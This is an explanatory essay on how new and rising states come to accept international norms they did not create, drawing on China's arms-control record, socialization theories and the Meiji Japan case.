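# How New and Rising States Are Socialized into Norms They Did Not Create

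## What it means for a new state to be socialized

States that join international society late find most of its rules already in place. Other governments have settled how states deal with one another, which weapons they may test and which countries they may sell nuclear reactors to. Socialization is the process by which a newcomer comes to accept a group's ways of thinking and acting. Scholars of international relations, who share the term with sociologists and social psychologists, study how states came to accept norms they had no part in making and whether they kept to them afterwards.

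The People's Republic of China is among the most closely studied cases. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations, and Beijing lacked the standing to object. Chinese leaders saw the ban as a way to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly, according to Gallagher's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). The three concluded a partial ban in 1963. Beijing called instead for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, and in October 1964 it tested its own bomb and promised the same day never to use one first, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. In June 1966, Beijing ruled out joining the treaty or attending any disarmament conference, as the New Zealand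 Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported. It also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Yet in 1980 China took a seat in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for multilateral arms control. Of the 21 agreements in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008), China took on one in the 1970s and seventeen between 1981 and 1998, including the NPT and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2007) asks why a rising power would bind itself in this way when doing so did not serve its material power.

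### The basic terms

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, stress that this standard contains an "ought", so an observer can recognize a norm by how others react. They disapprove when an actor breaches it and praise an actor that complies, or don't react to compliance at all if everyone takes the norm for granted. A norm in this sense need not be good. Slavery and imperialism, for example, rested on norms that their supporters thought were right. A norm is also distinct from the behaviour it prescribes. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea while a norm against them was forming, but it felt obliged to justify itself, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as evidence that the norm existed.

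A newcomer, which Johnston calls a "novice", is an actor that enters a society whose norms others made. A socializer is a state, organization or group that tries to get a newcomer to accept a norm. The Clinton administration tried to socialize China in the 1990s. Johnston, in his chapter of Ikenberry and Mastanduno's *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (2003), quotes Defense Secretary William Perry, who in 1995 described engagement as a strategy for getting China to act like a "responsible world power". International organizations can also be socializers. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the World Bank and the United Nations have resources and leverage over weak states, whereas campaigners who face a powerful government usually have to persuade it. The term "socializer" therefore applies whether the newcomer yielded to argument or to pressure.

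Socialization in the strict sense requires a state to endorse norms, not just yield to them. According to Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno, social scientists use the word for social interaction that leads novices to endorse the ways of thinking, feeling and acting that a group expects of them. Neorealists, who explain states' conduct by the distribution of power and the absence of a world government, use it more loosely. They argue that states copy the self-protective methods of the most successful states, and that those that fail to do so drop out of the system. Johnston objects that this is imitation and selection rather than socialization, and that selection had become rare by the late twentieth century because unsuccessful states had stopped disappearing.

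Internalization, the final stage of the process, means accepting a norm as right or as a matter of course and no longer weighing its payoff case by case. The difference shows in the reasons an official would give. An official who defends a test ban because it will lead to better trade terms is calculating. One who calls the ban the right thing to do, or cannot see why anyone would ask, has either internalized the norm or is good at sounding that way, and the difficulty of telling which recurs below.

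In all these definitions, "state" is shorthand for the diplomats, officers and technical experts who sit in the meetings and who may or may not change their minds. Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, points to the rivalry between the new arms control specialists in China's foreign ministry and the army and nuclear weapons community, which had more to lose from the treaties. Saying that China accepted a norm may mean only that one ministry accepted it and won the argument at home.

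### Four kinds of newcomer

Some newcomers were old states that the European powers admitted from outside. Japan and China in the nineteenth century had long traditions of diplomacy based on different premises. David Kang, in another chapter of Ikenberry and Mastanduno, describes the older Asian order as formally unequal, with neighbouring states recognizing China's primacy, whereas the European order treated sovereigns as formally equal. A government in this position had to learn foreign rules while convincing the existing members that it deserved their protection.

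States created by decolonization were in a different position because the society they joined had helped define them. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, decolonization had an openly normative purpose, which was to remake the identities of both the new states and their former rulers. A government that owes its existence to the norm of self-determination has an obvious interest in sovereignty, so its attachment to sovereignty is weak evidence of socialization. Its acceptance of norms that limit sovereignty is stronger evidence. These states also arrived when international society no longer let failed members disappear, which Johnston sees as a reason to expect more variety among them than neorealists predict.

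A revolutionary state that returns to the international order has to accept rules it once publicly rejected. In the 1960s China was trying to build a coalition of radical forces against both superpowers, and it had denounced arms control for years. Research on persuasion reviewed by Johnston finds that people hold an attitude more firmly after committing to it publicly, because they dislike appearing inconsistent. Such a state already knows the rules, but it has to accept them without appearing to surrender. China did this by gradually softening its language. Gallagher dates its milder tone on the NPT to the years after it restored normal relations with Washington in 1979 and with Moscow in 1982, a decade before it joined the treaty.

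A rising power may have belonged to international society for a long time, but its position is new. Others see it as having new responsibilities just as it becomes harder for them to reward or punish it. It can also try to change the norms while it is learning them. Scholars have begun to call this relationship "two-way" or "reciprocal" socialization, terms from the titles of articles by Xiaoyu Pu and Maximilian Terhalle that *Pathways to Socialisation* (2022) cites.

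A country can pass through several of these conditions. China met the European order as an outsider in the nineteenth century, came back to the United Nations as a revolutionary state in 1971 and has since become a rising power. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from China's case, because a norm it accepted in the 1980s, when it needed foreign capital and technology, applied twenty years later to a different government with different options.

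### What newness changes

Socialization ought to work best on actors with few settled positions. A senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that, before China took part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue for the Asia-Pacific, it did not know its interests on many regional questions. Nobody in Beijing had ever had to research subjects such as military transparency or preventive diplomacy. A government in that position cannot simply compare a proposed norm with its interests, because it works out those interests during the discussion.

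Lack of expertise has a similar effect. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* points out that China had never taken part in a major multilateral disarmament negotiation from beginning to end until the test ban talks of the 1990s. When Beijing allowed its ministries to set up trading companies around 1980, they made nuclear export deals that established suppliers had rejected, including power plants for Pakistan and small research reactors for Iran. Gallagher attributes this partly to a lack of motivation and partly to the government having neither the knowledge nor the legal authority to control such sales. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, leaders of its nuclear industry learned at the agency's meetings what other exporters considered acceptable. Novices depend on such sources because they have little information of their own to judge them by.

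A newcomer's status is also uncertain, and other members can raise or lower it. By the early 1990s many developing countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China's absence had become awkward for a government that wanted to be seen as a responsible nuclear power. Concern for status may move a state towards a norm without changing its opinion of the norm.

A newcomer to international institutions can already have settled views about strategy. Johnston's chapter treats China as a novice that was also firmly committed to realpolitik, the view that security comes from one's own power and that other states' gains are threats. If participation could soften the outlook of such a state, it would be hard to attribute the change to prior agreement.

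Gallagher doubts that any such softening explains the treaties. In her view, Chinese officials never learned to think about arms control as Americans do. They put declarations of intent and rules of behaviour ahead of numerical limits, and they made concessions when they believed that the nuclear powers were moving towards these ideas. The timing of the NPT decision supports her. The United States had been offering nuclear technology since 1985, but China joined only in 1992, after the superpowers had renounced the search for military superiority, scrapped their intermediate-range missiles and withdrawn tactical warheads from South Korea and from ships in the Pacific. On this reading, China accepted the NPT because the terms had improved. But her argument concerns nuclear doctrine, on which China had firm views. By her own account, officials had few views on export rules and acquired them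 from others, so socialization may well explain China's position on exports even if it doesn't explain its nuclear doctrine.

### Four grades of evidence

Of the ways a state can accept a norm, signing an agreement is the easiest to observe and the weakest evidence of socialization. The Chinese foreign ministry's 2008 list shows that China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 but gives no date of ratification. China also promised in 1994 and 2000 to restrict its missile exports, and Gallagher reports that serious questions about its compliance remained. A signature gives other states a text they can hold the signatory to, but governments sign for many reasons, and some expect never to have to give anything up.

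Compliance is better evidence of socialization when a state gives up something it wants, such as testing weapons it would like to improve or making a profitable sale. In China, the army bore the burden of the test ban and of new rules on land mines. But outsiders can induce even this kind of compliance with incentives. China grew more cautious about nuclear exports as its economy opened to trade, and Gallagher explains that it avoided controversial deals when it expected American sanctions to outweigh the profit. Someone who saw only the cancelled sales might have attributed them to the norm rather than to the threat of sanctions.

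The next grade of evidence is compliance that continues after the rewards and sponsors have gone. Washington had made membership of the NPT a condition for putting its nuclear cooperation agreement with China fully into effect. An observer can therefore learn little about the norm's influence from China's conduct while it was waiting for that benefit, and a good deal more from its conduct once the benefit is secure or no longer worth having. This evidence is scarce because it takes time to appear and because sponsors seldom withdraw completely. A state may also keep complying for other reasons, such as a new rival against whom the old rule is useful.

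The highest grade of socialization is defending the norm against others or teaching it to them. A state does this when it criticizes a friendly government for a breach, pays to enforce the rule, or gets newer states to accept it. Self-interest may explain this behavior too. The NPT recognizes China as one of five states that may have nuclear weapons, so China gains from defending the treaty whatever it thinks of the principle. When Beijing urges other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, it is promoting a norm of its own, so this is not evidence that it was socialized.

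A state carries a norm forward when it keeps, defends or teaches the norm after the original incentives and sponsors have weakened. Signing up to a norm, or complying with it at a sacrifice, does not show this, because a state can do both and still drop the norm as soon as the incentives change.

Calculation, habit and conviction can all produce the same behaviour. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* similarly separates strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion as routes by which institutions affect their members. Three states might each go twenty years without testing a nuclear weapon. One fears sanctions. In the second, the testing staff retired long ago and no minister has raised the subject since. The third state's government believes that testing is wrong. An outsider could not tell them apart until the sanctions lapsed or a general asked for a new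 warhead.

Researchers have tried to separate the motives without waiting for such an event. Johnston's chapter lists four conditions that evidence of persuasion would have to meet. The institution must be a setting in which persuasion is likely, the officials' arguments must move towards those that prevail there, behaviour must then change in the same direction, and neither threats nor side payments can have influenced the decision. The last condition is the hardest to establish. Ambrosetti objects that reputation and material power cannot be separated so neatly, because leaders can often turn a good reputation into resources. Ambrosetti also argues that official speeches are poor evidence of what officials believe. Both objections seem right to me as far as motive goes.

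The difficulty of knowing what officials privately think matters less when the evidence is a state's later conduct, because an observer can see whether the state still complies when nobody is rewarding it for doing so.

The governments and campaigners who create a norm usually have their own reasons for wanting it, which later adopters may not share. Before 1930, for example, no country granted women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, and it had taken more than eighty years for twenty states to do so. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries where no domestic movement was asking for it. These later adopters took on the norm without the struggle that had produced it. The same is true of a state that accepts limits on weapons, or rules about borders and trade, that others drew up for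 their own purposes. Does a state that did not share the founders' interests keep the norm once the founders can no longer reward it for doing so?

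## Why newcomers might conform, and when they would stop

Whether a state keeps following a norm after the founders can no longer reward compliance depends on why it complied. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, and each implies a different response when a payment ends, an audience loses interest or a sponsor withdraws. Few theorists state the response they expect, so readers usually have to infer it from the mechanism.

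### Competition and payment

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) makes the neorealist argument that states copy the most successful states or drop out of the system. This copying needs no sponsor, so a sponsor's withdrawal should not affect it. A state should stop copying when the method stops working, a better model appears or the danger passes. A norm that limits a state's power without making it safer should not take hold.

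The historical evidence for this kind of pressure is patchy. Many governments failed to balance against threats at all. Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno cites Dan Reiter's argument that governments deciding when and how to balance have often relied on their own historical experience instead of looking for the most successful example.

Strategic calculation is closer to everyday bargaining. A government complies with a norm if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Johnston counts side payments, a good reputation that carries over into other dealings, and information that reassures a government about its partners among the benefits. This process does not change what the government wants. As the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel puts it in *Why Comply?* (2001), agents leave a regime as they entered it. Conditionality, in which a state receives a reward only if it complies, is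 the clearest example. Checkel calls such compliance "tenuous" in *Persuasion in International Institutions* because the government recalculates when the reward ends.

Norms may affect which actions serve a state's interests. Schimmelfennig (2000) explained the spread of liberal norms from the Western community to Central and Eastern Europe as rational action in an international environment that norms had already shaped. On this account, a government can act from self-interest throughout and still end up behaving as the community expects.

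Some calculated compliance continues after the sponsor is gone. Where states mainly need to coordinate, as on which side ships pass each other, a norm serves as a focal point, the option everyone expects everyone else to choose. No state gains by departing from it alone. Rational-choice theorists of institutions accept that shared culture and experience can produce focal points, but according to Johnston they have shown little interest in where focal points come from. Such a rule can last for generations without anyone believing in it, so a norm's survival alone does not show that states believe in it.

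Membership in an international institution can also change a state's policy by strengthening one domestic group against another, even if neither group changes its mind. Checkel (1999), in *International Institutions and Socialization*, describes a related process in which campaigners and trade unions use an international norm to press their own government, often with help from networks abroad. Officials who give in treat the norm as a constraint and don't internalize it. In both cases, compliance depends on the balance of power inside the country. It could survive the loss of a foreign sponsor if the sponsor's local allies were still strong, but a coup or a lost election could end it even if the foreign rewards continued.

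### Copying, status and position

In mimicking, one of the three processes in Johnston's *Social States*, a newcomer copies established members because it does not yet know how to act. A delegation new to a disarmament conference, for example, might submit working papers and set up a specialist office at home because the other delegations have done so, without comparing this with the alternatives. Waltz's imitators, by contrast, copy whatever has brought others success. Nobody is paying the delegation to conform, so the end of a payment should not make it stop. It may stop once its officials have learned enough to judge that the practice doesn't suit them, but by then the specialist office has a staff and a budget, and its members have a reason to defend it.

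Under social influence, a state conforms to win status or avoid disapproval. As Johnston points out in his chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno, the state must identify at least a little with its audience, and only such an audience can confer the status it wants. The state values that status for its own sake but pursues it in a calculating way. Johnston complains that constructivists, who explain states' conduct by shared ideas and identities, often lump social influence and persuasion together as normative pressure.

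The two should lead to different behavior once the audience has gone. A state that complies for status can keep complying after losing every material benefit, as long as the governments whose opinion it values are still watching. It should stop when they lose interest, or when it begins to care more about a different audience with different standards. The second seems especially likely for a rising power, since other states have more reason to seek its approval as it grows.

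Acculturation is a broader idea from international law. A state acculturates when it adopts the practices of the surrounding society because others in that society follow them. The legal scholars Goodman and Jinks developed the idea in *How to Influence States* (2004) to explain how human rights norms spread. Their *International Law and State Socialization* (2005) argues that much of international law rests on the mistaken assumption that a regime must either coerce states or persuade them. Their later book, *Socializing States*, discusses acculturation alongside material inducement and persuasion. It includes mimicry among the social and cognitive forces that drive acculturation, so the concept covers some of what Johnston calls mimicking.

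Because the pressure to acculturate comes from a whole group, a state's conformity should depend little on any one sponsor and much more on what the group does. If most members of a region stopped holding contested elections, an acculturated state would have less reason to keep holding them, even if the treaty requiring them was still in force. Acculturation may also be superficial. A government can copy its neighbours' human rights commission without giving it any work to do.

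In role playing, people act as others expect someone in their position to act. An official who joins an international committee learns what its members expect of a delegate, such as which objections are in order and when to compromise. After a while the official acts accordingly without working out the payoff each time. Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, calls this Type I socialization. The official follows the role consciously, whether or not he or she agrees with it.

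Type I socialization should survive the end of a reward, at least for a time, because role players have stopped calculating what they gain by complying. It is more vulnerable to a change of role. An official who returns to a ministry of defence may find that colleagues there expect the opposite of what the committee expected. How much the official would retain from the committee is an open question, and *Socialization and violence* (Checkel 2017) treats the persistence of a group's norms in former members as variable. A state would undergo a similar change if it left an organization, or if it stayed while the meetings became a formality.

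### Persuasion

Persuasion means changing beliefs or preferences through argument, without threat or payment. Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno draws on social psychology to describe how this happens.

On the central route, a person weighs the argument. An official hears a claim that contradicts her view, checks it against the evidence and relates it to her other beliefs. She changes her mind because the case meets her own standards of proof. This takes effort, and it happens more often where people meet repeatedly and keep getting new information. It happens less often when the old belief is part of a consistent set, particularly about an enemy. A general who thinks weapons inspections are a cover for spying probably also has firm views about who the spies work for, and anyone trying to persuade him about inspections has to overcome those views too.

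On the peripheral route, a person judges a message by its source. People more readily believe members of their own group, recognized authorities such as scientists, and those they like. Liking grows with contact. A group they value also persuades them more when its members agree. Novices depend heavily on this route.

Persuasion also depends on the listener's history, since attitudes formed through personal experience are usually harder to change than those based on hearsay. In practice the routes to persuasion mix, because people think harder and more favourably about a proposal from someone they like. Johnston concedes that researchers can hardly isolate the effect of each route.

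He expects persuasion to work best under four conditions:

- The official has a strong reason to think hard about new information, for instance because the situation is unfamiliar or threatening.
- The persuader is an authoritative member of a small, close group to which the official belongs or wants to belong.
- The official has few settled attitudes that contradict the message.
- The official's superiors leave him or her a free hand, because the subject is technical or because they are ignoring it.

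The fourth condition makes it easier to persuade a diplomat but may make it harder to persuade his state. If his ministry pays no attention, he can change his mind freely, but he must then convince officials who heard none of the discussion.

Checkel adds that persuasion is more likely in small, private meetings and on questions that have not become politically charged. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied human rights, disagree about publicity. They argue that politicians who endorse rights in public become trapped by their own words and eventually believe them. Checkel doubts this because nobody has explained how being trapped turns into believing. If he is right, politicians will keep their public promises only while someone holds them to it.

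Checkel and Johnston also question the theory of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which many constructivists use when they write about persuasion. In that theory, the better argument should win. Checkel replies that a logically sound argument may achieve little if a weak debater presents it or if the listener holds deep beliefs against it. Johnston objects that the theory does not specify when argument will succeed. Saying that it succeeds between parties who trust each other only raises the question of how they came to trust each other. Successful persuasion also doesn't have to produce cooperation, since two governments can persuade each other that they are rivals.

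Checkel calls persuasion about norms "normative suasion" and its result "Type II socialization." The agent accepts the group's norms as right, may adopt its interests or even its identity, and eventually takes the norms for granted. Only Type II is full internalization, since a Type I official can comply fully for years while thinking the rules are foolish.

Internalized compliance should continue after the payments, the audience and the sponsor have gone, and Checkel expects it to be more robust and enduring than compliance based on incentives. It can still end if persuaded officials hear a better argument or find that the norm has become too burdensome. Officials who accepted the norm on trust should be more likely to abandon it than those who weighed the case for it, because they lose their reason for believing if a scandal discredits the source. A state may also abandon a norm without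 anyone in it changing their mind, if the officials whom a foreign committee convinced retire without passing their views on to their successors or writing them into law.

### Teachers and dominant powers

Martha Finnemore studied international organizations as teachers of states. In her account, an organization decides what a proper modern state should have, then promotes that idea to governments. UNESCO, for example, encouraged governments to set up national science bureaucracies, and Checkel notes that states did so without any obvious need. Payment explains such cases poorly, and according to Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno, states have pursued norms of this kind even when doing so seemed inconsistent with their own welfare or security.

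Johnston and Checkel both think Finnemore stops too soon. In Johnston's view, her account ends when the organization delivers its lesson to rather passive students. Checkel argues that without research inside the countries being taught, nobody can tell how the teaching affected national officials. A science ministry will probably survive after UNESCO's involvement ends because it has employees and a place in the budget. Whether it keeps doing what UNESCO intended depends on whether its staff learned anything, and a state's decision to create the ministry does not show that they did.

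*Socialization and Hegemonic Power* (1990), by John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan, examines how a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules for others, socializes weaker states. According to Johnston's chapter, they define socialization as the process by which other states internalize the hegemon's norms, join a community with it and accept its leadership. They distinguish three ways this happens. In normative persuasion, leaders of weaker states come to share the hegemon's beliefs and then change their policies. In external inducement, the hegemon uses economic rewards or threats to change those policies, and the leaders' beliefs change later. In internal reconstruction, the hegemon intervenes in the weaker state and rebuilds its institutions, as the United States did in occupied Japan and Germany after 1945.

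They argued that hegemonic socialization works mainly after wars and political crises, when the international order is being rebuilt and ruling groups at home are losing their legitimacy. Elites then need new ideas and new allies, and the hegemon can offer both. The elites have to accept the norms, because public enthusiasm alone has little effect on policy. If this is correct, a norm that a country's elite has come to believe in could survive the hegemon's decline, while one the elite follows only for money should lapse when the payments stop.

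Much therefore depends on whether compliance that begins as a bargain can turn into belief. Ikenberry and Kupchan thought that it often does. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the phrase "civilizing force of hypocrisy" to describe how speaking in public restrains people who use principled arguments for selfish ends. Checkel is sceptical of the further claim that this changes what they want, and asks for evidence that it ever happens. If it does, timing would matter, because a sponsor who withdrew before the change would leave a state with no reason to comply, while the same withdrawal ten years later might have no visible effect.

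### A worked illustration

In this invented example, each of three states loses 4 units by complying with a norm. The first gains 5 units in aid, the second gains 5 in status, and the third values the norm itself at 5. Each state complies if its gain exceeds its loss. The changes happen one after another, and none reverses.

| Stage | State that gains aid | State that gains status | State that values the norm |
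|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and audience in place, cost 4 | 5 − 4 = 1, complies | 5 − 4 = 1, complies | 5 − 4 = 1, complies |
| Aid ends | 0 − 4 = −4, defects | 5 − 4 = 1, complies | 5 − 4 = 1, complies |
| Audience leaves | 0 − 4 = −4, defects | 0 − 4 = −4, defects | 5 − 4 = 1, complies |
| Cost rises to 6 | 0 − 6 = −6, defects | 0 − 6 = −6, defects | 5 − 6 = −1, defects |

An observer can tell why each state complied because the incentives disappear one at a time while the cost stays at 4. If the cost had risen to 6 at the beginning, all three would have defected together, and their motives would have remained hidden. Even the state that values the norm eventually gives it up, so defection under heavy cost is poor evidence that a state never believed in the norm.

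Real governments have mixed motives, which makes it harder to infer why they comply. Suppose a state complies with a norm only when its total benefit exceeds 4 units. It gains 2 from aid and 2 from status, and values the norm itself at 1. When the aid ends, its benefit falls from 5 to 3 and it defects. It then appears to have complied only for the aid, although aid was less than half of its motive. A second state with the same threshold gains 5 from aid and values the norm at 5. It would keep complying after the aid ended, so its sponsor had been paying for something it would have done anyway.

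The arithmetic leaves out habit and full internalization. The state that values the norm at 5 still weighs it against the cost of complying, whereas a state that took the norm for granted would not. It might keep complying at a cost of 6 because no official had thought to ask about the cost. A budget crisis or a new minister could lead officials to ask, and the state would then have to work out how much it valued the norm.

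### Objections to the concept

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson argue that researchers can rarely prove persuasion, because they cannot observe what people believe. Officials who adopt a norm's language may have changed their minds, or they may have had no other acceptable response. Many rational-choice theorists share this worry. According to Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno, they also prefer to treat a state's preferences as fixed, because otherwise they cannot isolate the effect of its circumstances.

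Checkel replies that a researcher can narrow down the possibilities without reading minds. He asked members of European committees to rank how well coercion, bargaining, persuasion and imitation described their meetings, repeated the interviews over five years and compared the answers with confidential meeting summaries. He admits that this does not reveal what members were actually thinking. He also rejects the advice to study only what people say, because doing so leaves no way to tell a sincere argument from a tactical one. His reply justifies looking for persuasion, but such evidence can only make persuasion more or less likely, not prove it.

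Charlotte Epstein objects that the concept of socialization treats newcomers as children and the socializer as the adult who knows how to behave. The history of the research partly supports her. As Checkel recounts, sociologists and political scientists first studied socialization in families and schools, and tended to assume their subjects absorbed whatever values surrounded them. That assumption was doubtful even for pupils, and it fits diplomats worse, since adults arrive with their own views and loyalties and are likely to be affected less.

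More recent work pays attention to resistance. Manekin (2017), in *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence*, argues that individuals retain some control over their conduct even in an army, which has an unusually strong hold on its members. This answers the part of Epstein's criticism about passivity, but not the part about power. Checkel accepts that constructivists have neglected power, partly, he says, because they tend to study Western Europe, where power often works through institutions and is easy to overlook. He expects coerced compliance to end sooner than compliance that follows from learning new values, so researchers who neglect power could mistake coercion for teaching and expect a norm to last longer than it does.

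Checkel points out that most of the early studies on armies also failed to check whether recruits held military values before they enlisted, so what looked like the effect of training may have been a selection effect. States that join an organization because they already agree with its norms pose the same problem. They may well keep those norms after the sponsor leaves, but they did not get them from the sponsor.

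Checkel calls socialization a two-way street, although he mostly means that the target can resist. Pu and Terhalle mean that newcomers also change the socializers, which makes it harder to test whether a norm has lasted. In the illustration, the state that valued the norm at 5 defected when the burden of complying rose to 6. If it had been powerful enough to negotiate that burden back down to 4, it would have complied again without changing its mind. An observer who recorded only its compliance would credit the socializer, even though the state complied because it had changed the rule.

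## Historical cases of Meiji Japan and the states created by decolonization

Japan had to earn admission to a society of European states in the nineteenth century, while the states created after 1945 joined a society that had largely stopped requiring newcomers to qualify. Both histories are long enough to show which norms the newcomers kept once their membership was secure.

### The standard of civilization

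In the nineteenth century, European and American governments treated only "civilized" states as full members of the society that international law governed. To join them, a non-European state had to meet the "standard of civilization." *The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (Fidler 2001) lists the requirements, drawing on a 1984 book in which Gerrit Gong reconstructed the standard. A civilized state protected the basic rights of foreigners, including their freedom to trade, travel and worship. It had a bureaucracy that could run the country and organize its defence, Western-style courts with written codes, and a diplomatic service. It obeyed international law, which for Gong included the laws of war, and it followed the customs of Western societies.

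The last requirement could cover almost anything, and nobody ever codified the others. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, Europeans generally judged other countries by the forms of government then prevalent in Europe, and used the standard to control membership and justify colonial rule. Lai argues in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”* that the language of civilization disguised power politics. Its vagueness also helped Japan, which used the same language to argue for full membership.

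Western governments enforced the standard through treaties that kept their citizens out of local courts. In 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul general, obtained a treaty that let American consuls try Americans in Japan and limited Japan's control of its own tariffs. It also gave the United States any privilege that Japan later granted to another power, without requiring anything in return. Shahabuddin (2019), in *The ‘Standard of Civilization’ in International Law*, recounts that Harris kept citing the law of nations to negotiators who hardly knew what he meant. Other powers obtained similar terms. These "unequal treaties" gave Japan a reason to reform, because Western governments would give up their consular courts only when they trusted Japanese ones. This was an unusual form of conditionality, because the reward was the return of rights that the socializing states had taken away.

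### Legal reform and the laws of war

The Meiji government, which replaced the Tokugawa shogunate in 1868, sent several of its most senior leaders to America and Europe in 1871. They hoped to discuss the treaties but learned that Japan's laws would have to change first. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade helped draft a criminal code, which took effect in 1882. Japan adopted a constitution modeled largely on Prussia's in 1889 and a civil code in the 1890s. Ministers also gave balls for foreign diplomats at the Rokumeikan, a Western-style hall that opened in Tokyo in 1883. The dancing looks like mimicking, but the guest list suggests that the hosts also wanted status.

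Public opinion limited what the government could concede. The foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, offered to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts for cases involving foreigners, but critics attacked the offer and he had to resign in 1887.

On 16 July 1894, nine days before fighting began between Japan and China, Britain agreed to end its consular jurisdiction in Japan five years later. Japan's victory in the war therefore cannot explain Britain's decision, although it may well have led other governments to sign sooner. According to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, by contrast, the Western powers agreed to renegotiate only after that victory. The consular courts closed in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

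Japan joined the Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers in 1886. During the war with China, the legal scholar Ariga Nagao travelled with the army as an adviser, and afterwards he published an account in French of Japan's compliance, evidently for European lawyers. His task was awkward because Japanese troops had killed many prisoners and civilians after capturing Port Arthur in November 1894, and Western newspapers had reported the killings. The army did better against Russia ten years later, when it held more than 70,000 prisoners and foreign observers generally praised the conditions. The contrast is consistent with an army that cared about foreign opinion, though its discipline may also have improved.

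### The lesson about colonies

Suzuki (2005) argues in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society* that Japan also learned imperialism from the Europeans. In his account, the civilized members of European international society aimed, at least nominally, to coexist with one another, but they claimed a duty to civilize everybody else, by force if necessary. Japanese leaders met this coercive side first, and concluded that a civilized power had colonies and brought civilization to its backward neighbours. Suzuki is criticizing the English School, a group of scholars who study states as a society with shared rules, for describing Japan's entry mainly as the adoption of European law and diplomacy.

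Japan soon acted on this. In 1874 it sent troops to Taiwan, where local people had killed shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu islands, and justified the expedition as punishment of "savages". Two years later it imposed on Korea a treaty modelled on the unequal treaties it had itself signed. It abolished the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879, took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

Some of Suzuki's best evidence comes from Ryukyu, a kingdom that paid tribute to China. Matsuda Michiyuki, the Japanese official who ordered it to stop, cited international law, even though the king had no reason to regard that law as binding and Japan could have forced him to obey without mentioning it. Suzuki infers that Matsuda's legal argument was meant to impress the Western powers. When the Chinese minister in Tokyo protested, Foreign Minister Terashima Munenori replied that China's investiture of the Ryukyu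 kings was ceremonial, like the pope's recognition of European kings, and did not amount to governing the islands. The Ryukyuans then appealed to the legations of the United States, France and the Netherlands, with which they had treaties, and Japan responded by hastening the end of the kingdom.

China faced the same European pressure and reacted differently. Its officials bought Western weapons and used international law with Europeans, but they kept up tribute relations with their Asian neighbours. Suzuki attributes this to identity, arguing that Chinese leaders considered themselves at least as civilized as the Europeans and did not seek to join the Europeans' society. The comparison suggests that outside pressure alone does not explain Japan's choice, although China also had an old regional order to defend and Japan did not.

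The writer Okakura Tenshin noticed that Westerners seemed to approve of Japan for waging war. After the war with Russia, he remarked that they had thought Japan uncivilized while it practised the arts of peace, and had called it civilized since it began killing thousands of people in Manchuria.

Shahabuddin traces Japan's habit of ranking its neighbours to China's idea of a civilized centre surrounded by inferiors, which Japanese rulers had borrowed long before, putting themselves at the centre. They claimed superiority over Korea, and the Satsuma domain had controlled Ryukyu since 1609. In his view, Japanese thinkers treated the European standard as their predecessors had treated Chinese ideas, adopting it for their own purposes and then using it to assert supremacy. Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the most influential writers of the period, recommended Western civilization as a way to keep Japan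 independent but had little respect for its law. In 1878 he wrote that "a few cannons are worth more than a hundred volumes of international law." By 1885 he was advising Japan to deal with China and Korea exactly as Westerners did.

Some material in Suzuki's own thesis supports this view. The quarrel with Korea began in 1868, when the new Japanese government sent a letter that used a character for its emperor that Koreans reserved for the emperor of China. The historian Key-Hiuk Kim, whom Suzuki cites, connects the wording with loyalists who believed that Korea had once paid tribute to Japan. Japanese leaders also feared that Russia would establish itself on the peninsula. They therefore had reasons to want control of Korea that they had not learned from Europe. The European example better explains their methods, which included treaties, a civilizing mission and eventually a formal colony,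 and why they wanted Western governments to approve.

### From Paris to Manchuria

Victory over Russia in 1905 made Japan a great power, but Australia, Canada and the United States continued to restrict Japanese immigration. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan's delegates asked that the Covenant of the League of Nations promise equal treatment to the nationals of all member states, whatever their race. The Australian prime minister, Billy Hughes, led the resistance. The Japanese then reduced their request to a phrase in the preamble about the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. The phrase received eleven of seventeen votes in the drafting commission, including China's. Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous.

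The request concerned the nationals of member states and did not threaten colonial rule. That same spring, Japanese troops were suppressing an independence movement in Korea. Japan was asking for the treatment it thought a civilized power deserved, which fits Suzuki's account of what Japan had learned.

Suzuki believes that continued discrimination weakened the legitimacy of international society in Japan and helped cause the country's revolt against it in the 1930s. If so, the effect was slow. Japan took a permanent seat on the League's Council, accepted limits on its navy in 1922 and returned the Shandong concession to China. In 1928 it signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of policy. A rebuff in 1919 can hardly explain on its own a break fourteen years later.

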